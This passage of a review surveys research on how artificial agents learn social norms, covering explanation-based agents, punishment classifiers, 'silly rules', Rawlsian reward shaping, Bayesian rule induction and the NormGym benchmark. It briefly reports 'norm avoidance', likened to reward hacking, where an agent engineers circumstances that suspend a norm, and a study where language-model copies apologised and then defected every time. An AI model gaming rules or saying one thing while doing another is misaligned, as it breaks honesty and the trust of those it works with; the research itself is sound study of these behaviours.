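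Withholding a quarter of the private information did not make rationales less acceptable, and disclosing everything had no advantage over giving the rules alone. But the improvement in acceptance is only two percentage points. The paper reports the same effect sizes for acceptance as for payoff, 1.80 and 3.11, which is probably a copying error. In a second experiment, agents gave 70% of the weight to one value and 30% to the other. Exanna still had the highest payoff, but its lead over Share-All in acceptance was no longer statistically significant. The privacy measure is also incomplete. Tzeng and colleagues list as a limitation that agents can identify one another's types, so whether an agent values health or freedom is never private.

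The last row of the table shows a drawback of Exanna, although the paper counts it as a benefit. In the slides for her 2023 defence, Tzeng predicted that Exanna's agents would keep *more* closely to their goals than the others. They kept less closely to them, and she reported that Exanna improves payoffs and conflict resolution at the expense of adherence to goals. The 2024 paper calls this deviation from goals "flexibility" and treats a higher score as better. Most of the change is among agents that value freedom, whose deviation is 0.09 under Exanna and 0.06 under either baseline. Agents that value health deviate about as much in all three societies. Exanna's agents that value freedom receive more rejections at first, and some of them then give up their original goals and put on masks.

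Every norm that passed 90% in any of the three societies is a rule to wear a mask. One of them applies to an agent in the office that would rather not wear a mask, faces no risk of infection and meets a colleague who values health. The unmasked office worker was supposed to be able to excuse herself in that situation. The norms that emerged only under Exanna are mostly broader, and two of them require masks around colleagues regardless of risk or the colleague's values.

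### What an explanation adds to a warning

Charlie's warning in the café gives Becka a rule and the penalty for breaking it, which is useful if she did not know them. An explanation is meant for someone who knows the rule but applies it too widely. It states a condition under which the rule does not apply, so it can teach the rule's exceptions.

Agents learn a norm very slowly from sanctions alone. The phone simulations combine five places, four kinds of caller and two kinds of call, for a total of 40 situations. A scowl shows that ringing was wrong in one of them, but not whether the reason was the place, the caller or the lack of urgency. The explanation "I ring for urgent calls" covers 20 situations at once. The newcomer in *NormGym* has a harder task because it must infer a hidden norm from others' compliant behaviour and public sanctions.

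Explanations also change what the onlookers do. In the outbreak simulation, a healthy agent whose eyes are watering cannot tell those who would quarantine it that pepper is the cause. If agents in the Penalty society avoided the clinic because they might be quarantined by mistake, explanations might remove that reason without changing the rule.

So far, though, the simulations show that explanations can convey exceptions, but not that populations learn them. Ajmeri and colleagues do not list the norms their agents arrived at. In the two studies that do, the agents with explanations ended up with broader rules and fewer exceptions. A fairer test would lower neighbours' reward for the noise whether or not they approve of it, and then check whether explanations lead to rules such as "silence in the library, unless the call is urgent".

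In Alcaraz's *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a learning agent takes guidance from advisers that argue about whether a norm applies in its current situation. Writing down every reason that suspends or reinstates a norm is laborious, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts these reasons automatically. But an agent that knows the exceptions may exploit them. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designer did not intend. One feature Alcaraz varies when testing for norm avoidance is whether the agent itself creates the circumstances that suspend the norm, as Becka would if she arranged for a friend to make an "urgent" call whenever a meeting bored her.

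She could also lie about the call. Agents tell the truth in all three simulations with explanations, so a reason is always worth hearing. Ajmeri and colleagues suggested studying white lies, such as a father saying that his son is in hospital when he is in drug rehabilitation. Language models give a first indication of how far words and conduct can differ. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of identical models an invented result from a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. The models could then apologise and give a reason before choosing again. After defecting against a cooperative partner, Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 73% of the time if it had apologised and 41% if it had not. But in the 30 trials where one copy of Mistral Large 3 had exploited the other and neither knew of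 any earlier round, both copies apologised and then defected every time.

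## Can sanctions create a norm that nobody wrote down?

In the outbreak simulation, the agents enforced a rule that their designers had given them. Vinitsky and colleagues instead built agents that started with no rule, only the ability to punish one another. Groups of these agents came to enforce rules that nobody had programmed, though the rules were not always good.

### The Classifier Norm Model

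Vinitsky and colleagues call their design the Classifier Norm Model. Each agent has two neural networks and shares no parameters with other agents. The policy network chooses actions based on what the agent sees, and the classifier network estimates whether the group would punish what another agent is doing.

Agents punish one another with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these events, including those it was too far away to see. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database in which self-driving cars log one another's honks. Agents keep their rewards private, whereas most earlier methods that reliably produced cooperation required agents to see one another's rewards.

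Each entry in the record has two parts. The first is the image c that the potential punisher saw just before it acted. The second is a label z, which is 1 if it punished and 0 if it did not. The classifier converts the image into a probability of punishment, Ψ(c), and training adjusts it to minimise the average loss over the M entries:

L = (1/M) Σ [ −z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ]

For an entry where the agent punished, the loss reduces to −log Ψ(c). This is 0.11 if the classifier estimated the chance of punishment at 0.9, and 2.30 if it estimated 0.1. For an entry where the agent did not punish, the loss is small if the estimate was low.

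The agent then receives an internal reward, Ω, on top of its ordinary reward:

Ω = +α if it punishes and Ψ(c) is at least 0.5

Ω = −β if it punishes and Ψ(c) is below 0.5

Ω = 0 if it does not punish

An agent is rewarded for punishing what it expects the group to punish, penalized for punishing anything else, and neither rewarded nor penalized for holding back. Vinitsky and colleagues set β at twice α. Neither formula refers to a particular act, so the content of the norm has to come from what agents happen to punish.

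### Berries and a river

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of 384 berry patches, each red, green or blue. A berry is worth 1 point, except that half the agents get 2 for red and the other half get 2 for green. An agent can replant a patch in a different colour. Each patch bears fruit at a rate proportional to the number of patches of its colour, so a field of one colour yields about three times as many berries as an evenly mixed one. The agents therefore need to agree on a colour, and some of them must spend time planting while others eat.

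In Clean Up with Startup Problem, agents eat apples beside a river that has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster when there is much more of one kind than the other, and they don't grow at all if agents clean both equally. Again the agents have to agree on which kind to clean, and then enough of them have to clean it.

In both games, an agent's colour shows its recent behaviour. It takes the colour of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and it may turn grey after eating, which marks it as a likely free-rider. A hit from the beam freezes an agent for 25 steps. If it is hit again within 50 steps, it is removed for another 25 and loses 10 points. Agents also have selfish reasons to fire, since a frozen rival cannot take the nearest berry.

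Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the river game 10 times, and compared the results with those of agents that had no classifier. With the classifier, the most common berry colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and agents in the river game concentrated on one kind of pollution. Collective return rose in both games, though the paper plots the rise without stating its size. This measure adds up all the agents' points, including losses from punishment, but leaves out the internal reward for punishing, so that reward could not raise it directly.

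The total number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and increased in the river game, so the agents' improvement has to come from a change in when and whom they punished, rather than from punishing less. Vinitsky and colleagues checked this in the berry game by estimating how likely an agent of each colour was to be hit. Agents with the classifier punished grey agents, and agents that had planted the second most common colour, more than those that had planted the dominant one. This is evidence of a norm in the enforced sense, because deviation drew disapproval.

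The designers did influence what the norm could be about. The classifier judges from a single image, so it can only learn rules whose violation leaves a visible trace, and the colours supply that trace. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to change the berry game. When nearly every patch was the same colour, agents had little left to plant, so they turned grey and looked like free-riders. To avoid being mistaken for free-riders, they learned to recolour berries rapidly. The designers stopped the recolouring by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour takes over. The recolouring resembles the avoidance of the clinic in the outbreak simulation, if fear of a false alarm was the reason for that avoidance.

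### How an accident becomes a rule

At the start of training, agents fire roughly at random, and punishments are rare. If the classifier learned the true chance of punishment, its estimate would almost never reach 0.5, and agents would lose β nearly every time they fired. This doesn't happen because Vinitsky and colleagues sample up to 32 punishments and 1,024 cases of holding fire from each batch of events, and average the loss over each group separately. The few punishments count for as much as the many other cases, so the estimate passes 0.5 when an image leads to punishment more often than average.

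Suppose agents have punished grey agents in 20 of 1,000 opportunities and blue agents in 10 of 1,000. This difference of one percentage point might be pure chance, but the classifier turns it into a rule. Grey agents received two thirds of the punishments but only half of the approvals, so a fully trained classifier would give grey a value of 0.57 and blue a value of 0.40. From then on, every agent gains α for hitting a grey agent and loses β for hitting a blue one.

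The gap then widens by itself. Agents fire at grey agents more often, so the classifiers become more confident about grey, and free-riders learn to plant blue to avoid punishment. Because all the classifiers learn from the same public record, their predictions tend to match. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, which leads agents to cooperate and to do so in the same way.

The agents may settle on a colour that none of them prefers. Blue berries are worth only 1 point to everybody, but if agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and to punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to classify blue planters as approved. A blue field still produces three times as many berries as a mixed one. It would yield about 1.8 times as many points in total as an evenly mixed field, even if each agent in the mixed field ate its favourite colour first, for a group average of 1.67 points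 per berry. Changing from blue to red would double the points of half the agents and leave the others no worse off, apart from the work of replanting. But no agent can make that change alone. In a field with 374 blue patches and 10 red ones, a red patch bears fruit at about a thirty-seventh of the rate of a blue one, and whoever planted it is likely to be punished.

Blue fields appeared in many of the runs. A few drifted slightly later in training, perhaps because no agent prefers blue, but little changed overall after the first 100 million steps. The choice of colour is largely a convention, like driving on the left, but the duty to plant at all depends on enforcement, because a free-rider in a blue field eats as well as anyone.

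The same mechanism could also produce harmful norms. The classifier responds to any visible feature that correlates with punishment, and in these games agents can change their colour by changing what they do. If some agents had a fixed marking and happened to be punished slightly more often at first, the classifiers could learn to treat the marking as a violation. Those agents could not remove the marking, so they would go on being punished. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test such a case, but they acknowledge that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. They regard this as an advantage for modelling human societies, because people have such norms too.

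### What the model depends on

Vinitsky and colleagues tested which parts of the design matter by changing one part at a time in the river game and running each version ten times.

| Change | Effect on collective return |
|---|---|
| The classifier keeps learning throughout | Rises sharply at first, then falls quickly |
| Agents learn only from punishments they observe directly | Better than no classifier, worse than the full model |
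| α and β are both 0.9, instead of 1 and 2 | Slightly worse than the full model, still better than no classifier |

In the full model, Vinitsky and colleagues stop training the classifier after 50 million steps in the river game and 100 million in the berry game. The agents go on learning whom to punish and how to avoid punishment, but their idea of what the group disapproves of is fixed. The researchers aren't sure why this is necessary, but they suggest two explanations. Once agents rarely break the norm, the classifier gets hardly any new examples of violations and may lose its ability to recognise them. Or agents may still hit cooperative neighbours by accident, and the classifier may then learn to label cooperation as a violation.

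The weighting of the loss makes the second explanation more plausible. A classifier that flags whatever agents punish more than average will always flag something. Once free-riders have disappeared, the remaining differences are accidental, and the process that created the norm can replace it with a pointless one. Freezing the classifier seriously limits the result, because the group can then no longer revise a bad norm, and the designers chose when to freeze it by watching when it became accurate.

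The loss from private punishment is easier to explain. An agent that learns only from what it sees has fewer examples, and they may be unrepresentative. Public sanctions speed up agreement, but the model still works without a complete record of them.

The size of the internal reward seems to matter least. Most of the benefit remained even when it was set to 0.9. At that setting, an agent loses less reward for punishing against the norm than it gains from an apple, so it can come out ahead by hitting a rival to take its apple.

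### Who pays for punishing?

Everyone in the group benefits when free-riders start working, but only the punisher gives up payoff to make them work. An agent would do best to work, so that it isn't punished, and leave the punishing to others. If every agent does this, nobody punishes and the norm collapses, as it did in Axelrod's norms game. This is called the second-order free-rider problem because agents free-ride on others' punishing rather than on the original work.

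The Classifier Norm Model encourages agents to punish by giving them an internal reward for it. In the berry game, a correct hit earns 0.2, a fifth of an ordinary berry. In the river game it earns 1, as much as an apple, which may be why agents there fired more often than those without a classifier. Punishing also has little direct downside, since firing takes only time that the agent could have spent eating. The model does not penalise agents that fail to punish, whereas Axelrod's metanorm did.

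In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the penalty for punished agents much larger and had the environment reward the agents that punished them.

| Simulation | Cost to the punisher | What makes punishing worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's norms game | 2 points | Nothing, unless others punish those who hold back |
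| Outbreak | None | Nothing needed, since the designers fix how often agents react |
| Classifier Norm Model | Time | An internal reward of 0.2 or 1 |
| Köster and colleagues | 20 points, and time | 35 points if the target has broken a rule |

The willingness to punish did not arise by itself in any of the last three studies. Vinitsky and colleagues justify the internal reward by citing research suggesting that people are motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of, but this doesn't explain where the motive comes from. Köster and colleagues mention Henrich and Boyd's idea that a slight tendency to copy what others punish could be enough if groups sometimes punish members who fail to punish. Köster and colleagues also conjecture that agents in their own simulation would learn to punish non-punishers if the environment marked non-punishers as offenders, but they did not test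 this.

A fixed motive to punish also leaves out the metanorms that people appear to learn. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) points out that metanorms vary substantially between societies, which suggests that people learn them from those around them. Agents in the Classifier Norm Model learn what to punish, but α and β, which never change, determine how keen they are to do it.

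### Practice on a pointless rule

Agents must also learn to punish well, which means recognising an offender, chasing it and aiming, all from raw pixels. Köster and colleagues asked whether agents would learn this faster if they had more rules to enforce, even useless ones.

The agents forage in a world with berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent starts to get only 1 point from each berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so the cause is very hard to identify. Discounting isn't the main obstacle, since with the agents' discount factor (γ = 0.99), a loss 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its value.

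Köster and colleagues trained populations under three conditions:

- With no rules, agents can fire at one another, but it never pays.
- With the important rule, an agent that eats the poisonous berry changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it cannot see its own mark.
- With the added "silly rule", eating one particular harmless berry has the same effect.

Firing takes 20 points from the punisher and 35 from the target. If the target is marked, the punisher receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Even a correct punishment therefore lowers the group's total by 20 points. The penalty equals the loss from about twelve poisoned berries, and it usually comes much sooner than the poison takes effect. An agent can therefore learn from punishment to avoid the berry without having to learn that it is poisonous.

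Each population had 12 agents with separate networks, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step episode. Only agents in the two conditions with rules learned to avoid the poison, and their collective return ended up higher than that of agents without rules, even after counting the reward lost to punishment.

Adding the pointless rule helped further, but only for a time. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten equal periods and compared 15 populations that had only the important rule with 15 that had both. Populations with both rules had significantly higher returns in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the first two differences remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. Köster and colleagues counted each population as one observation, because agents that train together influence one another, so these p-values are more trustworthy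 than those in the outbreak study.

The order in which agents learned explains the advantage. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, since those shots are a waste for both sides. Then they became better at hitting marked ones. They started to avoid the forbidden berries last, because they had little reason to while offenders usually got away. With two forbidden berries there were more offenders early on, so agents had more practice at punishing and reached the last stage sooner. Later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with only one to avoid.

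Köster and colleagues also tested agents individually by placing each in an empty room with a single object and timing its approach. Agents trained with the pointless rule were quicker to fire at a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. Among populations with only the important rule, those whose agents were quick to punish early in training were much less likely to eat the poison later (r = −0.86). Among populations with both rules, the correlation was weaker (r = −0.46) and not statistically significant, perhaps because nearly all of them punished a lot.

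The benefit comes from the practice that extra violations provide, so the rule doesn't have to be pointless. A second useful rule would presumably provide the same practice and be worth having in its own right. The pointless rule also had little downside, since it banned only one harmless colour out of 23. Banning half the berries would provide more practice but could easily do more harm than good.

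Pointless rules had a different advantage in an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, which Köster and colleagues' *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) summarises. Members decided whether to stay in a group based on whether they believed it still enforced its important rules. When pointless rules were not too burdensome, they helped groups keep their members after a shock to that belief, because members had more chances to see enforcement. The rules helped by giving members information about the group, rather than practice as in the berry experiment.

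Both studies supplied the rules in advance, so they show how a pointless rule could be useful, not how one would arise. The Classifier Norm Model may explain how one arises, since it turns accidents into rules whether or not the rules have a purpose. But nobody has shown that groups keep pointless rules because of the practice they provide. Köster and colleagues say that anyone proposing this explanation would need to show that the benefit to the group outweighs the advantage to members who ignore the rule.

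### Building in concern for the worst-off

If learning agents can settle on norms that serve only some of them, or none, designers may want to influence which norms arise. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) does this with agents called RAWL·E. They use the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to choose whatever makes the worst-off member as well off as possible.

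After each action, a RAWL·E agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It adds an amount ξ to its own reward if the minimum rose, subtracts ξ if it fell, and adds nothing if it stayed the same. Woodgate and colleagues liken the bonus to happiness at helping others and the penalty to guilt. In the experiment, ξ is 0.4, and the penalty applies instead when the agent could have raised the minimum but did something else. This rule is more sensible than the formula because health falls at every step, so the formula would penalize agents for the passage of time.

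Four agents gather berries, eat them, or throw them to one another. In the main scenario, each agent has its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. An agent's well-being is an estimate of how many days it has left to live. Woodgate and colleagues compared RAWL·E with ordinary learners over 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Allotment scenario | Ordinary learners | RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|
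| Inequality of well-being (Gini index, 0 is equal) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten in total | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode (steps) | 47.36 | 48.19 |

RAWL·E halved inequality and raised the lowest well-being by half, without a significant difference in berries eaten or more than a negligible difference in survival. The printed settings contain an error, though. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step would still have 4.5 after 50 steps, yet some episodes ended early because all the agents had died.

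RAWL·E agents learned more norms of sharing, such as throwing a berry when they are healthy, have some berries, and see that a neighbour is doing badly. With only four agents, all of them must adopt a norm for it to meet the usual 90% threshold. The designers didn't write the rule, but they in effect wrote a principle in its place, and the resulting rewards lead almost directly to the rule. An ordinary learner gets a reward of 1 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing it. A well-fed RAWL·E agent gets 0.8 for eating, or 0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off agent instead, and 0.9 for a throw that helps.

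The agents also need to know how well everyone else is doing. That is easy in a simulation, but Vinitsky and colleagues wanted agents to be able to keep this kind of information private. RAWL·E agents also reward and penalise only themselves, so they could not sanction a selfish agent that joined the group and kept all its berries. Combining the two designs might help. Agents could use maximin to decide what deserves disapproval and public sanctions to enforce those judgements, though each agent's incentive to help the worst-off would then compete with its incentive to punish what the group punishes.

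### Norms as correlated equilibria

Game theory can help identify which norms could last without punishment. Building on a 2019 theory by Morsky and Akçay, *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) treats a norm as a rule for responding to a signal. The rule specifies how an agent should act on the signal and how it should expect the other agent to act. If each agent does best by following the rule whenever it expects the other to follow it, the result is a *correlated equilibrium*. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the agents' actions are independent of each other, as they would be without a shared signal.

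The standard example is a traffic light in the game of chicken. Two cars approach a crossing, and each driver stops or goes. One common choice of payoffs for each driver is as follows.

| | Other driver stops | Other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 3 | 1 |
| Go | 3.5 | 0 |

Without a light, the symmetrical Nash equilibrium is for each driver to stop at random two thirds of the time, which gives an average payoff of 2.33. With a pair of lights, both could show red 40% of the time and otherwise one red and one green. A driver who sees green knows that the other sees red, so going is best. A driver who sees red knows that the other has a 57% chance of seeing red too. Stopping is then worth 2.14 and going is worth 2.00, so stopping is better. Both drivers therefore follow the lights out of self-interest and average 2.55.

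Drivers would do better still if both lights were red more often, since they get 3 each when both stop. If both were red 80% of the time, drivers would average 2.85 as long as they all obeyed. But a driver who saw red would then be 89% sure that the other was stopping, and would expect 3.11 from going and only 2.78 from stopping, so the norm would break down. An expected penalty of more than a third of a point for running a red light would restore it, so sanctions can support a better norm than self-interest alone.

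Puelma Touzel also works out which norms would spread if agents copied rules that earned more, and the best norm does not always take over. When the two lights are both red half the time, almost any starting mixture of rules ends with everyone obeying the lights. When they are both red only a fifth of the time, a considerable share of starting mixtures leads to the opposite norm, in which drivers go on red and stop on green. With the payoffs in the table, drivers who all follow the opposite norm average 1.8, compared with 2.4 if they all obeyed the lights. But a driver who alone obeyed would average only 1.4, and no other rule would earn a lone driver more than 1.8, so the population is stuck for much the same reason as the agents in a blue field.

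The analysis covers pairs of agents that meet at random and already know which signal to attend to, a far simpler setting than a field of 16 learners. But it suggests one way to understand the public record in the Classifier Norm Model, as a common signal to all agents about what the others expect, even though nobody designed the record to favour one colour. Puelma Touzel similarly suggests that agents could take their signals from one another's earlier actions, so a norm would not need a separate signal such as a traffic light.

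## Can an agent learn a norm by watching others?

A group can need far fewer punishments if agents also learn from seeing others punished. In the invented example, Becka learned to stay home after three quarantines. A town of 100 such agents, each learning only from its own punishments, would need 300. If every agent learned as much from a neighbour's quarantine as from its own, three would be enough. Learning by watching others comply could reduce the number further, since nobody would have to break the rule.

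An ordinary Q-learner can't learn in either way. The only reward in its update is its own, so a neighbour's quarantine leaves its table unchanged. The agents in the outbreak simulation learned from one another because they shared a table, and Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did so because each trained a classifier on a public record of punishments. Compliance is harder to learn from than punishment. Someone who walks past the café may be following a rule about illness, or may just not want coffee. To tell the difference, an observer needs some idea of what the person would have done without the rule.

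### Inferring a rule from behaviour

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that reason this way. The agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own marked land and an appearance that shows its role, such as cleaner or farmer. A newcomer learns the community's rules as follows.

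1. It starts with a list of 68 candidate rules, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. One forbids taking apples from another agent's land, and another tells cleaners to clean the river when more than 30% of it is dirty.
2. It gives each rule a prior probability, meaning its probability before any evidence, of 0.05.
3. When another agent acts, the newcomer works out how likely that action would be if the rule were in force, and how likely if it were not. To do this, it plans from the other agent's position, assuming that the agent wants apples and dislikes breaking rules.
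4. It multiplies the odds on the rule by the ratio of the two likelihoods, as Bayes' theorem prescribes.
5. It obeys every rule whose probability has reached 0.95.

In the third step, the probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the action's value. Q is the same kind of value as in Q-learning, but the agent computes it by planning ahead with a model of its world instead of learning it by trial and error.

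Suppose a newcomer considers only two rules. Rule A forbids taking apples from other agents' land, and rule B forbids taking apples at all. As in the simulation, an apple is worth 1 and breaking a prohibition subtracts 1. An agent next to an apple can take it or walk on, and walking on is worth 0. If no rule forbids taking the apple, the agent takes it with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and walks on 27% of the time. If a rule forbids it, taking the apple is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent is equally likely to take it or walk on. The prohibition therefore makes walking on 1.86 times as likely and taking the apple 0.68 times as likely.

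The newcomer first sees agents pass up ten apples on other agents' land, which both rules forbid taking. It then sees agents take ten apples from their own land, which breaks rule B but not rule A. The table shows the probability the newcomer gives each rule.

| | At the start | After ten apples passed up | After ten apples taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, updated separately | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
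| Rule B, updated separately | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Rule A, updated jointly | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Rule B, updated jointly | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The first two rows follow the method of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, who update each rule as though it were the only one. Both rules get full credit for the same ten observations, so the newcomer stops taking apples altogether. It starts again as soon as it sees one agent take an apple from its own land, which lowers the newcomer's belief in rule B to just under 0.95. A learner that considered the rules together would treat either one as a possible explanation of the first ten observations and wait for more evidence. (The last two rows assume that breaking both rules at once is no worse for an agent than breaking one.) But with 68 rules there are about 3 × 10²⁰ combinations to consider, which is why Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan update each rule separately.

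While collecting apples, an agent that has accepted some rules assigns a penalty to each move they forbid. When an obligation comes into force, the agent stops collecting and plans the quickest way to fulfil it, still avoiding forbidden moves.

### How quickly the newcomer learned

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put one newcomer among three agents that already followed two prohibitions and three obligations, and repeated the test 13 times. After 300 steps, the newcomer had learned 83% of the norms. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which it gave an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

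It also learned many rules that nobody was following. Only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the false rules followed from real ones, since an agent that cleans the river at 30% dirt also cleans it at 40%. Others reflected the way the world worked. Because the cleaner kept the river from getting very dirty, newcomers came to believe that nobody may move when dirt exceeds 55%. More observation made the problem worse, as the share of accepted rules that were real had been 47% after 75 steps.

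Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the "millions" that agents need when they learn norms from reward alone. That figure comes from earlier studies, not a side-by-side test, but the gap is real. The classifiers of Vinitsky and colleagues kept learning for 50 or 100 million steps. Much of the difference comes from what the newcomer knows beforehand. It has a list that includes all the right rules, a good model of its surroundings and a full view of what everyone does, and it correctly assumes that the others share one set of norms. The agents that needed millions of steps also had to learn to move and find food. Planning takes more computation at each step, so the method may not save computing time even though it needs less experience.

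### Norms that outlive their followers

A norm can outlast every agent that follows it if newcomers learn it in time. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested this with six agents of different ages, two in each role. Three knew the five norms at the start. When an agent reached the end of its life, a newcomer replaced it. Each newcomer started by giving every rule a probability of 0.05. Agents could not punish or reward one another.

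The prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Every agent can demonstrate a general prohibition at almost any time, but only a cleaner can demonstrate a cleaner's duty, so a young cleaner had just one other agent to learn from.

The way agents handled uncertainty probably contributed. In this experiment, each agent drew a new set of rules to obey every ten steps instead of using the 0.95 threshold. It included each rule with the probability it currently assigned to that rule. If an agent gave an obligation a probability of 0.5 and needed 20 steps to fulfil it, it had to draw the obligation twice in a row, which had a one in four chance of happening. If it drew the obligation only the first time, it stopped halfway, and the others saw another cleaner leave the river dirty.

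Norms could last without sanctions here because the designers made every agent want to comply with whatever norms it believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists and also gives agents a motive to comply. Their experiment shows that observation can also provide that evidence. But Becka, who gains from going to the café, might learn the rule perfectly by watching her neighbours and then ignore it.

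In a last experiment, three agents started with no norms at all. Each tried out rules at random, the others took this as evidence that the rules were real, and the group converged on a shared set. Many of the rules were pointless. In 6 of the 13 runs, for example, the agents came to believe they must not move while facing east. (The printed figure is 0.46%, which must mean 46%, since one run in 13 is already 8%.) This is the same bandwagon effect as in the Classifier Norm Model, but without any punishment. Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to prevent such rules in a simulated hospital by letting agents test a rule in practice before relying on it. Their agents learned two real clinical protocols and did not come to believe strongly in any of 30 decoys.

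### NormGym

The agents in these experiments rely heavily on the candidate list, which an agent entering a real community doesn't have. *NormGym*, the test bed from November 2026, measures how well current AI agents do without one. A newcomer enters a simulated café with five to nine other agents, which wear orange, green or blue. The newcomer has errands, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a door, and a hidden norm applies to everyone. NormGym's 50 norms are arbitrary, so a language model can't have learned them from its training text. Most of the other agents obey the norm, but one ignores it so that the newcomer has violations to observe. When an agent breaks the norm, a red cross marks that agent for one step.

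The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm. At each step it sees a picture of the room, chooses to move or wait, and writes down what it thinks the norm is and how confident it is. It takes its last belief into the test and can't revise it there. Each norm has three test episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a library or a post office. *Joint success* means that the newcomer finishes both errands without breaking the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so an agent that ignores the norm and heads straight for its goals scores zero.

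| | Joint success, café | Joint success, new places | Errands done, café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Deep reinforcement learner, simple network | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Deep reinforcement learner, image network | 12.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
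| Best human attempt at each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 17 of 150 episodes. The three episodes for each norm depend on the same learned belief, so chance could explain a lead that large. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models, but no *NormGym* results for them seem to be available.

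The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it doesn't measure how well a typical person does, because it counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which makes about four attempts per norm. If each attempt either succeeded or failed, people who succeeded 41% of the time would reach 88% on the best of four. The average person may therefore have done worse than Claude Opus 5.

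The deep reinforcement learners use Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. Each had a million steps of practice on a single norm, 5,000 times as many as the language models, and still did much worse. They could see the red crosses on other agents, but they learned only from their own rewards. They earned 10 points for finishing an errand and lost 20 for breaking the norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they finished nearly all their errands in the café but usually broke the norm on the way. With the penalties, they learned that moving was dangerous but not which moves the norm forbade, so they waited on 55% of steps and never moved in about a fifth of episodes.

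### Following a norm and finding it

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success in the café more than doubled when the researchers told it the norm. More than four fifths of its failures disappeared, so most of them came from not knowing the norm rather than being unable to follow it. The improvement varied a lot with the kind of norm.

| Kind of norm | Number | Example | Inferring the norm | Told the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
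| Access | 12 | Everybody must leave by the left door | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| Procedure | 11 | Nobody may move on three turns in a row | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag | 20.8% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | 11 | Each colour of agent has its own exit | 48.5% | 84.8% |

An agent can learn from a single red cross that a door is off limits, but it needs to see the positions of several agents to learn the shape of a queue. Claude Opus 5 still scored 66.7% on queues, so the task is possible for a language model.

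In other settings, part of the difficulty is that a model doesn't look for a norm. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) showed language models group chats of 20 to 34 messages and asked them to write the next one. In each chat, two or three messages followed an unstated local norm, such as answering bad news with a practical question instead of sympathy. There were no sanctions, so the models could learn the norm only from other people's compliance. With no hint, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the 38 chats and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 36.8%. When the prompt added that a repeated pattern or norm might be present, these rates rose to 81.6% and 84.2%. The models could evidently infer most of the norms but often did not apply them unprompted.

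The same sentence did little for other models. GPT-5.5 gained one chat and Mistral Medium 3.1 lost four. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged every reply, including its own, but the pattern held when Winiarek and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rejudge them. In *NormGym*, the prompt already tells the newcomer to work out the group's norm, so failures there must have another cause.

### Own mistakes and other agents' mistakes

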